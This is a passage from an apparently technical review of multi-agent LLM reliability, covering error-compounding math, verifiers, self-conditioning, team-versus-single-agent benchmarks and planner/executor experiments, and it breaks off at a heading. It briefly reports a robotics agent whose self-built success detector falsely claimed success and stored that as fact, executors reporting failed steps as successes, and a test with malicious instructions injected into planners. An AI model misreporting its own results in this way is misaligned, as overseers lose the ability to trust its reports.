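Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, calculates how much a team's chance of failure falls if its orchestrator can detect errors. Each of n workers does a separate subtask and gets it wrong with probability e. If nobody checks, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is at most n times e. If the orchestrator detects and removes a share d of the errors, this upper bound falls to n(1 − d) times e. With three workers and e = 0.1, the team fails 27.1% of the time without checking and 14.3% of the time if the orchestrator catches half the errors.

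Banu calls the multiple of e "error amplification", which can make teamwork sound worse than it is because the multiple compares a team doing n subtasks with one agent doing a single subtask. One agent that did all three subtasks with the same error rate on each would also fail 27.1% of the time. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of checking, but not whether a team is less reliable than a single agent. Banu notes that the amplification factors Kim and colleagues measured fall in the predicted order, but they are not estimates of n or d.

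This hub is a special case of Dastidar's verifier that repairs every error it catches and raises no false alarms. If it repaired only three quarters of the errors it caught, the team in the example would fail 17.6% of the time. The theorem also leaves out the hub's own mistakes. With those included, the team's success rate is multiplied by the chance that the hub gets its own part right, so it again cannot exceed q.

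Another of Banu's theorems says that a handoff message cannot give its receiver more information about a result than the sender had, and that it gives less if it leaves out something relevant. The receiver then has to reconstruct what is missing or work without it. This limit applies only to the message, so an executor that can open the checkout page may learn something that the previous agent never knew.

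### When the assumptions fail

Steps in the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, and it completes 67% of ten-step tasks, compared with the 60% calculated from 0.95^10. Using average step accuracy as p in p^n underestimates an agent's reliability whenever difficulty varies between tasks.

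Not every error ruins a task. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in single-agent runs, mostly with models from 2025. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. If an agent with a per-step success rate of p = 0.95 fully repaired half of its errors before they did any harm, its success rate over ten steps would rise from 60% to 78%.

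Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, which fits the chain formula, since one remaining error can be enough to make a task fail. Some of the errors must have been harmless, or the reviewers were wrong to call them errors, because agents that recovered from none still completed some tasks.

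Shared mistakes, however, make a verifier less effective, because it is least likely to catch an error that it would have made itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed more often when they were wrong.

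These tests measured how models answer questions, not how they check an agent's work. But if the verifier with c = 0.80 shared half of the executor's errors and never caught those, its real catch rate would be 0.40, and the formula's success rate over ten steps would drop from 82% to 70%. Dastidar provides limited direct evidence. When the model that had edited the spreadsheets also checked them, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Those were single runs, and the replacement checker differed in its training as well as its independence.

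A verifier's mistakes can spread too. *SEAR* (2026) describes a robotics agent that built its own success detector from sixteen attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved the verdict in memory as a fact, and later sessions relied on it. Dastidar's formula counts each missed error once, at the step where it occurs, so it would understate this kind of damage.

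### An agent's own earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models didn't need to plan or to recall anything from training. Most were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

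To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, so context length was not their main problem, but they still got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Models learn in training to continue a text plausibly, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

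The formula p^n gives the chance of a run with no errors, and in such a run the model never sees an error of its own. Self-conditioning therefore doesn't by itself show that p^n is too optimistic, although it is often taken as a reason to think so. It reduces the chance of recovering after the first mistake, so it matters most for systems that rely on recovery, including any system that replans.

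Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Other work on reasoning models is less encouraging. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on step-by-step problems, but less often on one logic test. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed only a small part of the errors in a model's reasoning. Both papers study mistakes within a single answer, where the wrong reasoning is still in the model's context.

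Newer models also still do worse on long tasks than on short ones. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. The score declined least when the model ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming harness. A constant error rate per step would also produce a decline, so this result doesn't show that self-conditioning persists.

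Using a single p for a whole step hides differences between its parts. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, process 400 records in a row. Its errors in recognizing duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200, while it made no errors in counting the records. But when Serval changed the count in one of the model's earlier answers, the model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before each message corrected the model's count within two steps. The value most likely to carry an error forward may therefore be one the model otherwise handles perfectly.

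An obvious remedy is to keep old mistakes out of the context. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns helped, though their task needed nothing older than the last total. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up context and introduced new errors.

Removing a mistake from an agent's history is riskier when the mistake has changed something outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 saved situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value. With the history untouched, the models got 50% of the next entries right. Rewriting the history to show the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in place outside it, lowered this to 44%. A note identifying the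 error and giving the correct value brought accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content. Much of that gain came from supplying the correct value, which a real system often won't have.

In a second test, the researchers undid a database change and varied the message agents had received about it. Agents completed 45% of tasks when the message correctly reported a failure and 28% when it falsely reported success. When the change had gone through, agents did better with the success message.

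Agent-E starts a new browser agent for each subtask, which should therefore reduce self-conditioning, because the new agent doesn't see the earlier mistakes. The effects of those mistakes remain on the website, though, so if one executor has put the wrong room in the basket, the handoff to the next one needs to include that.

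## Experiments comparing orchestrated teams with a single agent

Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on how many mistakes the orchestrator catches and how much information is lost in its handoffs, which only experiments can measure. Most of the experiments below test orchestration itself, but usually with several workers running at once, so they apply less well to a system like Agent-E.

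### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. A centralized team had an orchestrator and three workers. The table gives average scores across the models.

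| Benchmark | What the agent does | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answers an entry-level analyst's questions | 35% | 63% | +80.8% | Centralized, 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finds information spread over several websites | 32% | 32% | +0.2% | Decentralized, 35% |
| WorkBench | Handles email, calendars and customer records | 63% | 62% | −1.2% | Decentralized, 66% |
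| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported problems in real software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% | Hybrid, 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Completes tasks at a command line | 34% | 28% | −19.2% | Independent, 35% |
| PlanCraft | Crafts items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% | Hybrid, 35% |

The gain on financial analysis and the loss on PlanCraft were almost the same size, at 28 and 29 percentage points. The average change across the four kinds of team and six benchmarks was −0.3%. That average poorly predicts the result on any particular job, because results ranged from −70% for independent teams on PlanCraft to +80.8% for centralized teams on financial analysis.

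The traces suggest that a team helps when a task splits into parts that each need their own agent. For a question about a merger, one worker can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent went through such sources one after another and covered less. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

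The budgets in Kim and colleagues' experiments were less closely matched than they claim. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for every arrangement, but a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per token. Since overall success rates were almost identical (46.3% for centralized teams and 46.6% for single agents), the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The larger budget favored the teams, so their failure to do better on average is stronger evidence against them. The experiments also don't show how much of the teams' gain on financial analysis a single agent could have matched with 45 steps.

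Coordination grows faster than the team does. For n agents, Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four leaves each agent too little to reason with. That conclusion may be too strict. When they tried teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

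### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results: if a single agent already succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to hurt. The rule comes from a regression, a formula that they fitted to predict scores from properties of the model, the task and the team. Let z be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted effect of a larger team is then proportional to

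0.040 − 0.236z

This changes from positive to negative as the single agent gets stronger. It reaches zero at z = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

Results for individual models also seem to show teams helping weak agents and hurting strong ones. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralized team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 70% to 55%. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, so it depends partly on luck. A model whose solo score was unusually low or high by chance would probably score closer to its average on the next run, whether alone or in a team. That would produce the same pattern even if teams made no difference.

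The exact threshold deserves little weight. The 95% interval around the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself could put the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 260 combinations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so it was no longer statistically significant. They still call saturation their most robust finding, but the result that remained significant was the single-agent score as a predictor on its own. Its coefficient is positive, which shows that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on, but doesn't show that teams stop helping.

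For centralized teams, the rule is a fair reason to expect little benefit when a single agent does well, but not enough reason to build a team when it does poorly. These teams scored lower than single agents on all three benchmarks where single agents averaged more than 45%, though only slightly lower on two. On the three where single agents averaged less, the teams scored higher on one, about the same on one and lower on one.

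The full regression, with 20 parameters, explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A four-parameter version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measures of coordination add very little. An earlier version of the study by Kim and colleagues, with four benchmarks, had an R² of 0.524.

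The formula ranks arrangements better than it predicts scores. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for guessing, but those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried it on web browsing with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), it wrongly picked the hybrid team each time.

On that browsing test, the newer models did score higher in a centralized team than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80% alone and 75% in a centralized team. If teams mainly help where single agents are weak, they should become less useful on any given task as models improve. These models date from late 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the stronger single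 agents of 2026.

The study has weaker evidence that teams are badly suited to tasks with many tools. This claim rests on a term that multiplies the number of tools by an arrangement's efficiency, meaning its success rate divided by its relative number of turns. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement, and the term's coefficient is negative. Taken at face value, this means that single agents do worse relative to teams as the number of tools grows, which is the opposite of the claim. The term was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. The raw results don't support the claim either, since centralized teams did 1% worse than single agents on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, and 19% worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

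### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams, which have no orchestrator, and 4.4 for centralized teams, which have one. These factors can't be multiples of a single agent's task failure rate, because single agents failed about 53% of tasks, and 17 times 53% is far more than 100%. The factors therefore don't show that adding an orchestrator prevents three quarters of a team's failures.

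The factors are estimates, based on the tokens in traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues measured failed tasks separately, dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and found a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged across all six benchmarks, centralized teams failed 54% of tasks, practically the same as single agents, while independent teams failed 63%, a ratio of 1.18.

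The trace-based factor did not significantly predict scores in the regression (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single-agent score was significant, but not after correcting for testing 19 terms. Kim and colleagues also used a single value of the factor for each arrangement across all benchmarks, so the regression could hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

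The study's breakdown of mistakes is better evidence that orchestrators catch errors. The rate of context omissions, in which an agent fails to use something established earlier, was 16–25% with single agents and 8% in centralized teams. Contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9%. Numerical errors that build up over several steps fell less, from 21–24% to 18%. Teams also made new mistakes in coordination, such as misreading a message or assigning conflicting tasks, at a rate of 2% in centralized teams but 12% in hybrid ones, where workers also message each other. On average, catching more errors didn't lead centralized teams to finish more tasks.

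### More machinery and more tools

Developers can also add recovery steps, rather than more agents, to an orchestrated system. Mittal (2026) tested this in *ChromaFlow*, using a planner-directed system on the 53 validation questions in GAIA's easiest level. The system answered 29 correctly with its original settings and 27 with expanded orchestration and recovery. With the expansion, error reports in the logs rose from 62 to 141, mentions of failed tools from 170 to 282, and the estimated cost from $197 to $232.

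Mittal points to retries as one cause. Trying again helps when a website is briefly unavailable, but not when a file doesn't exist. Pointless retries use time and money without giving the model new evidence, and a system that runs short of time may answer without checking properly. A trial on 20 questions had suggested that the fixes would help, but the full test didn't confirm this, which shows that small trials can be misleading.

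A drop of two questions is too small to show that the new machinery reduced accuracy. Ten answers changed between the runs, six for the worse and four for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. Mittal ran each version only once, with different random seeds, and a later run with stricter controls on the search provider got 30 right. The evidence for extra noise and cost is stronger than the evidence for lower accuracy. All three versions used a planner, so the test had no single-agent baseline.

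Adding an agent can also interfere with those already in a team. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from September 2025, defines tool-space interference as cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make the whole system less effective together. For example, if a developer adds a GitHub specialist to Magentic-One, the orchestrator must choose between the website, the command line and the specialist for any GitHub task. The agents can also lose track of each other's work. If one switches to another version of the code in the browser, the version in the terminal stays the same.

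Microsoft Research surveyed 1,470 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found 775 tools with clashing names, including 32 called "search". One server offered 256 tools, although OpenAI suggests giving a model fewer than 20 at a time. GPT-4.1 also judged that 3,536 of 5,983 tool results with no error flag described an error. An executor that relied on the flag could therefore report a failed step to its planner as a success.

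The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but Microsoft Research did not measure how many tasks fail because of it. SAP came closer to measuring this. In its test, performance on simple tasks was much lower with 200 specialist agents than with a short list of agents.

### One writer or many

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice a day apart. One was Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) for keeping one agent with the whole context.

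In Yan's example, a planner asked to copy the game Flappy Bird assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, so a final agent has to combine two parts that don't fit. Copying the original request to both subagents would help with the misunderstanding, but they could still choose different visual styles because neither sees the other's work. Yan concludes that agents should share full traces, not just messages, because every action involves unstated decisions. The simplest way to do this is with one agent. For jobs too long for its context, Yan suggests a separate model that condenses the history.

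Yan also cites a planner-executor split that programmers largely abandoned. In 2024, many large models were bad at producing correctly formatted code edits, so developers had them describe each change in words and had a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often made the wrong edit when the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, it was more common for one model to decide on and make the edit in a single action. This is a practitioner's account with no figures, but it shows how a handoff can remain in use after the weakness that justified it is gone.

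The next day, Anthropic reported that its research system had outperformed a single agent running the system's lead model, Claude Opus 4, by 90.2% on an internal test. One question asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The system's agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

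This comparison did not give the team and the single agent equal token budgets. Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, another test of finding information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens, and argues that one agent can't fit so much work into its context. Testing this argument would require a single agent with the same token budget and a good way to condense its history.

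The two positions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Research subagents mostly read, so a misunderstanding leads to duplicated or missing findings, which the lead agent can often fix by asking again, whereas programming subagents write code that has to fit together. Anthropic also called most programming a poor fit for teams, and had seen misunderstandings like those in Yan's example. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

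Each company has since moved towards the other's position. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now runs teams of agents in its products, and that they work best when only one agent writes and the others advise or review. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among child agents and combines their results. This seems to relax the one-writer rule, since the child agents presumably write code too. Yan describes several problems with this arrangement. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well and assumed that the child agents could see what they saw. Child agents didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed.

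In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers to start with a single agent. It had seen companies spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better prompts for one agent worked equally well. In October, it advised using fewer subagents and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, which it said can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. This advice rests on engineers' judgment rather than controlled comparisons, but Anthropic had earlier promoted the benefits of teams of agents.

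Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a general reason for such changes: the software around a model reflects assumptions about what the model can't do, and those assumptions go out of date as models improve. Splitting work among agents only to keep contexts short depends on such an assumption. Splitting it so that agents can search many sources at once should remain useful for longer, because reading takes time however capable the agent is.

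### Teams that prove theorems

Some large teams of agents have succeeded at work with many dependencies and many writers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three kinds of processor. Yan points out that demonstrations like this have a simple success criterion that a program can check, which most real software lacks.

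Mathematics allows an even stricter test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run took about eleven days, and the finished proof contains no placeholders for unproved steps.

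The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform built partly by two members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which and organizes the work into "missions" that people and agents can work on in parallel. The run required 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic adds that the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, with a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse it. The agents ran in a harness based on Claude Code and used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

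Their plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they didn't have to invent the overall strategy. In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database. This suggests that agents can coordinate such a project without a specialized mathematics platform, though they still need a shared record of the work.

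The August run needed parallel work to finish in eleven days. It produced about six billion output tokens, so a single agent would have had to write more than 6,000 tokens a second to finish in the same time. At 100 tokens a second, it would have needed almost two years. These figures explain the team's speed, but they don't show whether it used its tokens more efficiently than a single agent would have.

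Lean also removes much of the risk in a handoff. An agent that uses an intermediate theorem needs only its exact statement, not how another agent proved it. Two agents can prove neighboring theorems in completely different styles and the results will still fit together, unlike in Yan's game example, where the style was part of the result.

Above all, Lean is an almost perfect verifier. In Dastidar's terms, its catch rate is close to 1 and its false-alarm rate is close to 0, so a wrong proof wastes tokens but doesn't introduce errors into later work. This makes repeated attempts very effective. If an agent proves a theorem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. An agent with a 20% chance per attempt would have about a 99% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, and Lean would identify the proof that works.

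Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, but the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for a mathematician to check by eye. Office requests are seldom stated so precisely. In the hotel example, no program could verify that $360 was the full price unless someone had first specified which taxes and fees to include. Repeated attempts are also riskier when they change something outside the conversation. A team can discard 19 failed proofs and waste only computation, but 19 incorrect expense requests would already have been filed.

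## Experiments on planner quality, memory and checking

Experiments that change one part of a team at a time can show which part limits it, unlike comparisons of a whole team with a single agent. They vary, for example, the planning model, the history each agent keeps, how far ahead the plan reaches or who checks the work. Some test planner-executor systems directly. Others test how one model plans its own tool calls, which is evidence about planning but not about handoffs.

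### Weak planners and weak executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planner-executor systems on 84 user tasks in four settings: banking, the workplace chat program Slack, travel booking, and office email and calendars. The planner could look up data but not change it. It wrote instructions for an executor, which called functions such as one for scheduling a payment, and it could replan after reading the results. The researchers varied the planner's and executor's models separately and ran each pair five times. The table shows the share of tasks completed by two pairs, each combining a stronger and a weaker model.

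| Stronger and weaker model | Both roles stronger | Weaker executor only | Weaker planner only | Both roles weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 70% | 72% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 41% | 34% | 30% |

In both model families, a weak planner reduced performance more than a weak executor did, but the gap was much larger with the GPT models. With those models, the weaker planner lowered performance by about 22 percentage points, and the weaker executor did not lower it at all. With the Gemini models, the weaker planner lowered it by 31 points and the weaker executor by 24.

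A stronger executor did not make up for a weak planner. GPT-5 mini completed fewer tasks than GPT-5 nano when both followed plans written by GPT-5 nano. The stronger executor may have followed bad instructions more thoroughly, but the experiment doesn't show why.

Among stronger models, the choice of planner made little difference. Nine pairs of Claude and DeepSeek models all scored between 75% and 85%. GPT-5 did slightly better as a planner when its executor was GPT-5 nano (72%) than when it was another GPT-5 (68%), which supports giving routine steps to a cheaper model.

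Acting was easier for these executors than for a browsing agent because they called ready-made functions and didn't have to find buttons on unfamiliar pages. The results therefore probably understate how much the executor matters on the web. The researchers also removed some tasks that had never succeeded, which raises every score, and didn't include a single-agent baseline. In separate tests with malicious instructions, corrupting the planner usually did more harm than corrupting the executor.

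### Which agent needs a memory

Dong and colleagues also varied which agents could see the record of earlier steps in the same task. Four of their nine model pairs show the range of results.

| Planner and executor | Separate memories | Shared memory | Planner only | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 85% | 86% | 87% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 83% | 85% | 72% |
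| Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles | 60% | 67% | 62% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 80% | 58% | 27% |

Removing all memory lowered scores by 8 to 40 points across the nine pairs. Giving memory only to the planner worked about as well as giving each agent its own, and scores differed by less than 5 points in seven of the nine pairs. This supports designs such as Agent-E, where each new executor starts without history and the planner keeps track of the task.

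The exceptions were the two pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, which lost about 10 points when the executor had no memory. One of them scored 22 points higher with shared memory than with planner-only memory. So executor memory can matter, although Dong and colleagues conclude that it generally doesn't. They didn't test a system in which only the executor had memory, so it is unclear whether the planner in particular needs memory or whether memory in either agent would be enough.

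The researchers allowed more rounds between planner and executor in the memory tests than in the earlier comparison. With separate memories in both cases, the GPT pairs scored 10 to 16 points higher with the extra rounds and the DeepSeek pairs 5 to 7 points higher, while the Gemini pairs scored 1 to 9 points lower. For some models, the gain from being able to try again was about as large as the gain from a better planner.

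### Full plans and single steps

A planner can write out the whole plan at the start or decide on one step at a time. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia. In one version, the model wrote every tool call in advance and replanned only when a call failed. In the other, it chose each call after reading the previous result. Both versions used the same model, tools and worked examples. The experiment mostly tested how one model plans its own tool calls, although the Wikipedia questions used small search and reasoning agents as tools.

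Full plans and step-by-step planning differed in accuracy by less than 4 points in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Full plans were more accurate by 15 and 17 points in two of the others, both with Gemini 3 Flash. Step-by-step planning was more accurate by 10 points in the remaining one, Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions.

Otani and colleagues conclude that there is no statistical evidence of an advantage for step-by-step planning. Their own regression partly contradicts this, because it shows a statistically significant advantage on the Wikipedia questions with two of the four models. Those questions involve searching through text, so they resemble web research more than the database questions do.

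Full plans reduced token use the most when there were many tools, because a step-by-step agent rereads every tool description before each call. With 27 tools, the step-by-step agent read 2.7 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the agent with a full plan, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times as many with two tools.

The researchers also measured each question's depth, meaning its longest chain of dependent calls. For example, comparing Google's headcount with that of Instagram's parent company has a depth of three, because an agent must identify the parent, look up its headcount and then compare the two numbers. Greater depth lowered accuracy for both methods. Step-by-step planning generally didn't reduce this loss, although it gives the model more chances to notice a mistake.

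Otani and colleagues tested how the methods coped with unreliable tools by making the database reject any name that didn't match exactly and limiting the Wikipedia search to one document instead of ten. Most models lost similar amounts of accuracy whether they planned step by step or used full plans. The clearest exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which lost 19 points on the Wikipedia questions when planning step by step and 6.5 with full plans.

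Part of the reason was repetition. With the limited search, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call on 67% of questions when it planned step by step, and on 14% when it wrote full plans. In one step-by-step run, it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, found nothing, and soon sent the same query again. The version with a full plan turned to the other director in the question and later came back to Schlesinger with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the rest of the plan makes a model reconsider its approach.

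These tools failed visibly by returning nothing, which triggered a new plan. The hotel search that returned $360 would not have triggered one, because $360 is a valid number. Replanning only after errors is therefore riskier on websites, where wrong results often look correct.

### Judging plans before they run

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested planning without execution. They gave 12 models tasks from 22 fields, and a language model judged the plans using reference solutions. GPT-5 wrote a correct full plan for 74.5% of tasks, GPT-4o for 19.5% and the weakest open model for 8.4%. In another part of the test, the models were given the record of a half-finished task and chose the next one to three actions. All 12 did better at this, with GPT-5 at 77.4% and GPT-4o at 57.6%.

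The gap doesn't show that agents should plan one step at a time, because an agent that does so has to choose well many times in a row to finish a task, while a full plan only has to be right once.

The same caution applies to the benchmark's test of distracting tools. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten plausible but irrelevant tools, GPT-5's share of correct full plans fell from 77% to 55%, and its share of correct next steps fell from 85% to 79%. Full plans had the larger drop, but they also contain more choices. If a full plan had ten steps, the drop would mean that accuracy per step fell by about 3%, which is less than the 8% relative drop for next steps.

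These results seem to conflict with those of Otani and colleagues, who found full plans no more fragile than single steps. The findings probably differ because Otani and colleagues let the agent replan after a failure, while Sun and colleagues judged the plan before any tool had run. A full plan may well contain more mistakes at the start and still work if the system can detect them during execution.

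Planners also had trouble with broken tools and impossible tasks. When an essential tool returned an error and a substitute was available, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, switched to the substitute in 78% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 44% and tried the broken tool again in 24%. When the researchers removed a required tool, GPT-5 identified the task as impossible in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%. In a planner-executor system, a planner that failed to identify an impossible task would assign executors work they could not complete.

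Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results by having three models carry out 400 simulated tasks. Each model worked without a plan, with its own plan, and with its own revision of that plan after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. On the 200 tasks in ToolSandbox, a simulation in which tool calls change stored data, the unrevised plans changed scores by −2 to +3 points compared with no plan. The revised plans raised scores by 3 to 6 points compared with the unrevised ones.

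The plans improved much more than the execution results. For GPT-4o on ToolSandbox, the share of correct plans rose from 61.5% to 84.5%, while the execution score rose by only 4 points. The gains may also be smaller in a deployed system. The critic was a stronger model than those it advised, and it probably had access to some of the reference material, since its instructions forbade it from leaking hidden information.

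Self-criticism was less useful. Sun and colleagues had six open models revise their own plans, with or without the benchmark's list of error types. The share of correct full plans rose by 13 to 29 percentage points with the list, but changed by only −5 to +7 points without it. Revising next steps with the list helped none of the models, and revising them without it made five of the six worse by 7 to 11 points. Feedback from a separate critic that used the list improved full plans by 25 to 38 points and next steps by 1 to 9 points.

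### Checking the results

Dastidar's study of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, measures the benefit of checking separately from the benefit of the software around the model. Dastidar works for the company that sells Leni. The main test ran one agent with a verifier on 400 spreadsheet tasks, so it did not test a planner with executors.

Claude Opus 4.6 edited the workbook with software that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model couldn't see the values its formulas would produce. A spreadsheet program then recalculated the workbook, and a small trained verifier compared the values with the user's request. If the verifier found a problem, Opus tried to fix it and the verifier checked again.

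Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.25%. Leni's prompts, tools and other scaffolding raised the score by 9.5 points to 89.75%, and the verification loop added another 1.5 points to reach 91.25%. The score for Opus alone comes from a public leaderboard entry with a three-line prompt, so the 9.5 points include every difference between that entry and the company's own setup, and don't show which part of the scaffolding helped.

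The verifier flagged eight faulty workbooks and missed another 32. Opus repaired six of the eight, which accounts for the loop's 1.5-point gain. Dastidar estimates that a verifier that caught more errors could add up to 8 points, while better repairs could add at most half a point.

When Opus checked its own work, the loop rescued only two tasks. This swap test was preliminary, and the difference was four tasks out of 400. Two full runs of the standard setup disagreed on 11 tasks, although server failures during the earlier run probably explain ten of those. The company didn't test a strong model from another developer as the verifier, which would have helped separate the effect of independence from the effect of training.

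Leni uses a planner with several executors for web research and other multi-step tasks. On GAIA, the company estimates that a basic agent with tools would score about 60%, adding a planner and executors would raise this to 70%, and choosing a suitable model for each step would raise it to 74%. The full system, with its verification loop, scored 75.2%. The pattern matches the spreadsheet test, but the intermediate figures are rough internal estimates and the comparison didn't control for computing budget.

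### Letting the planner write the checks

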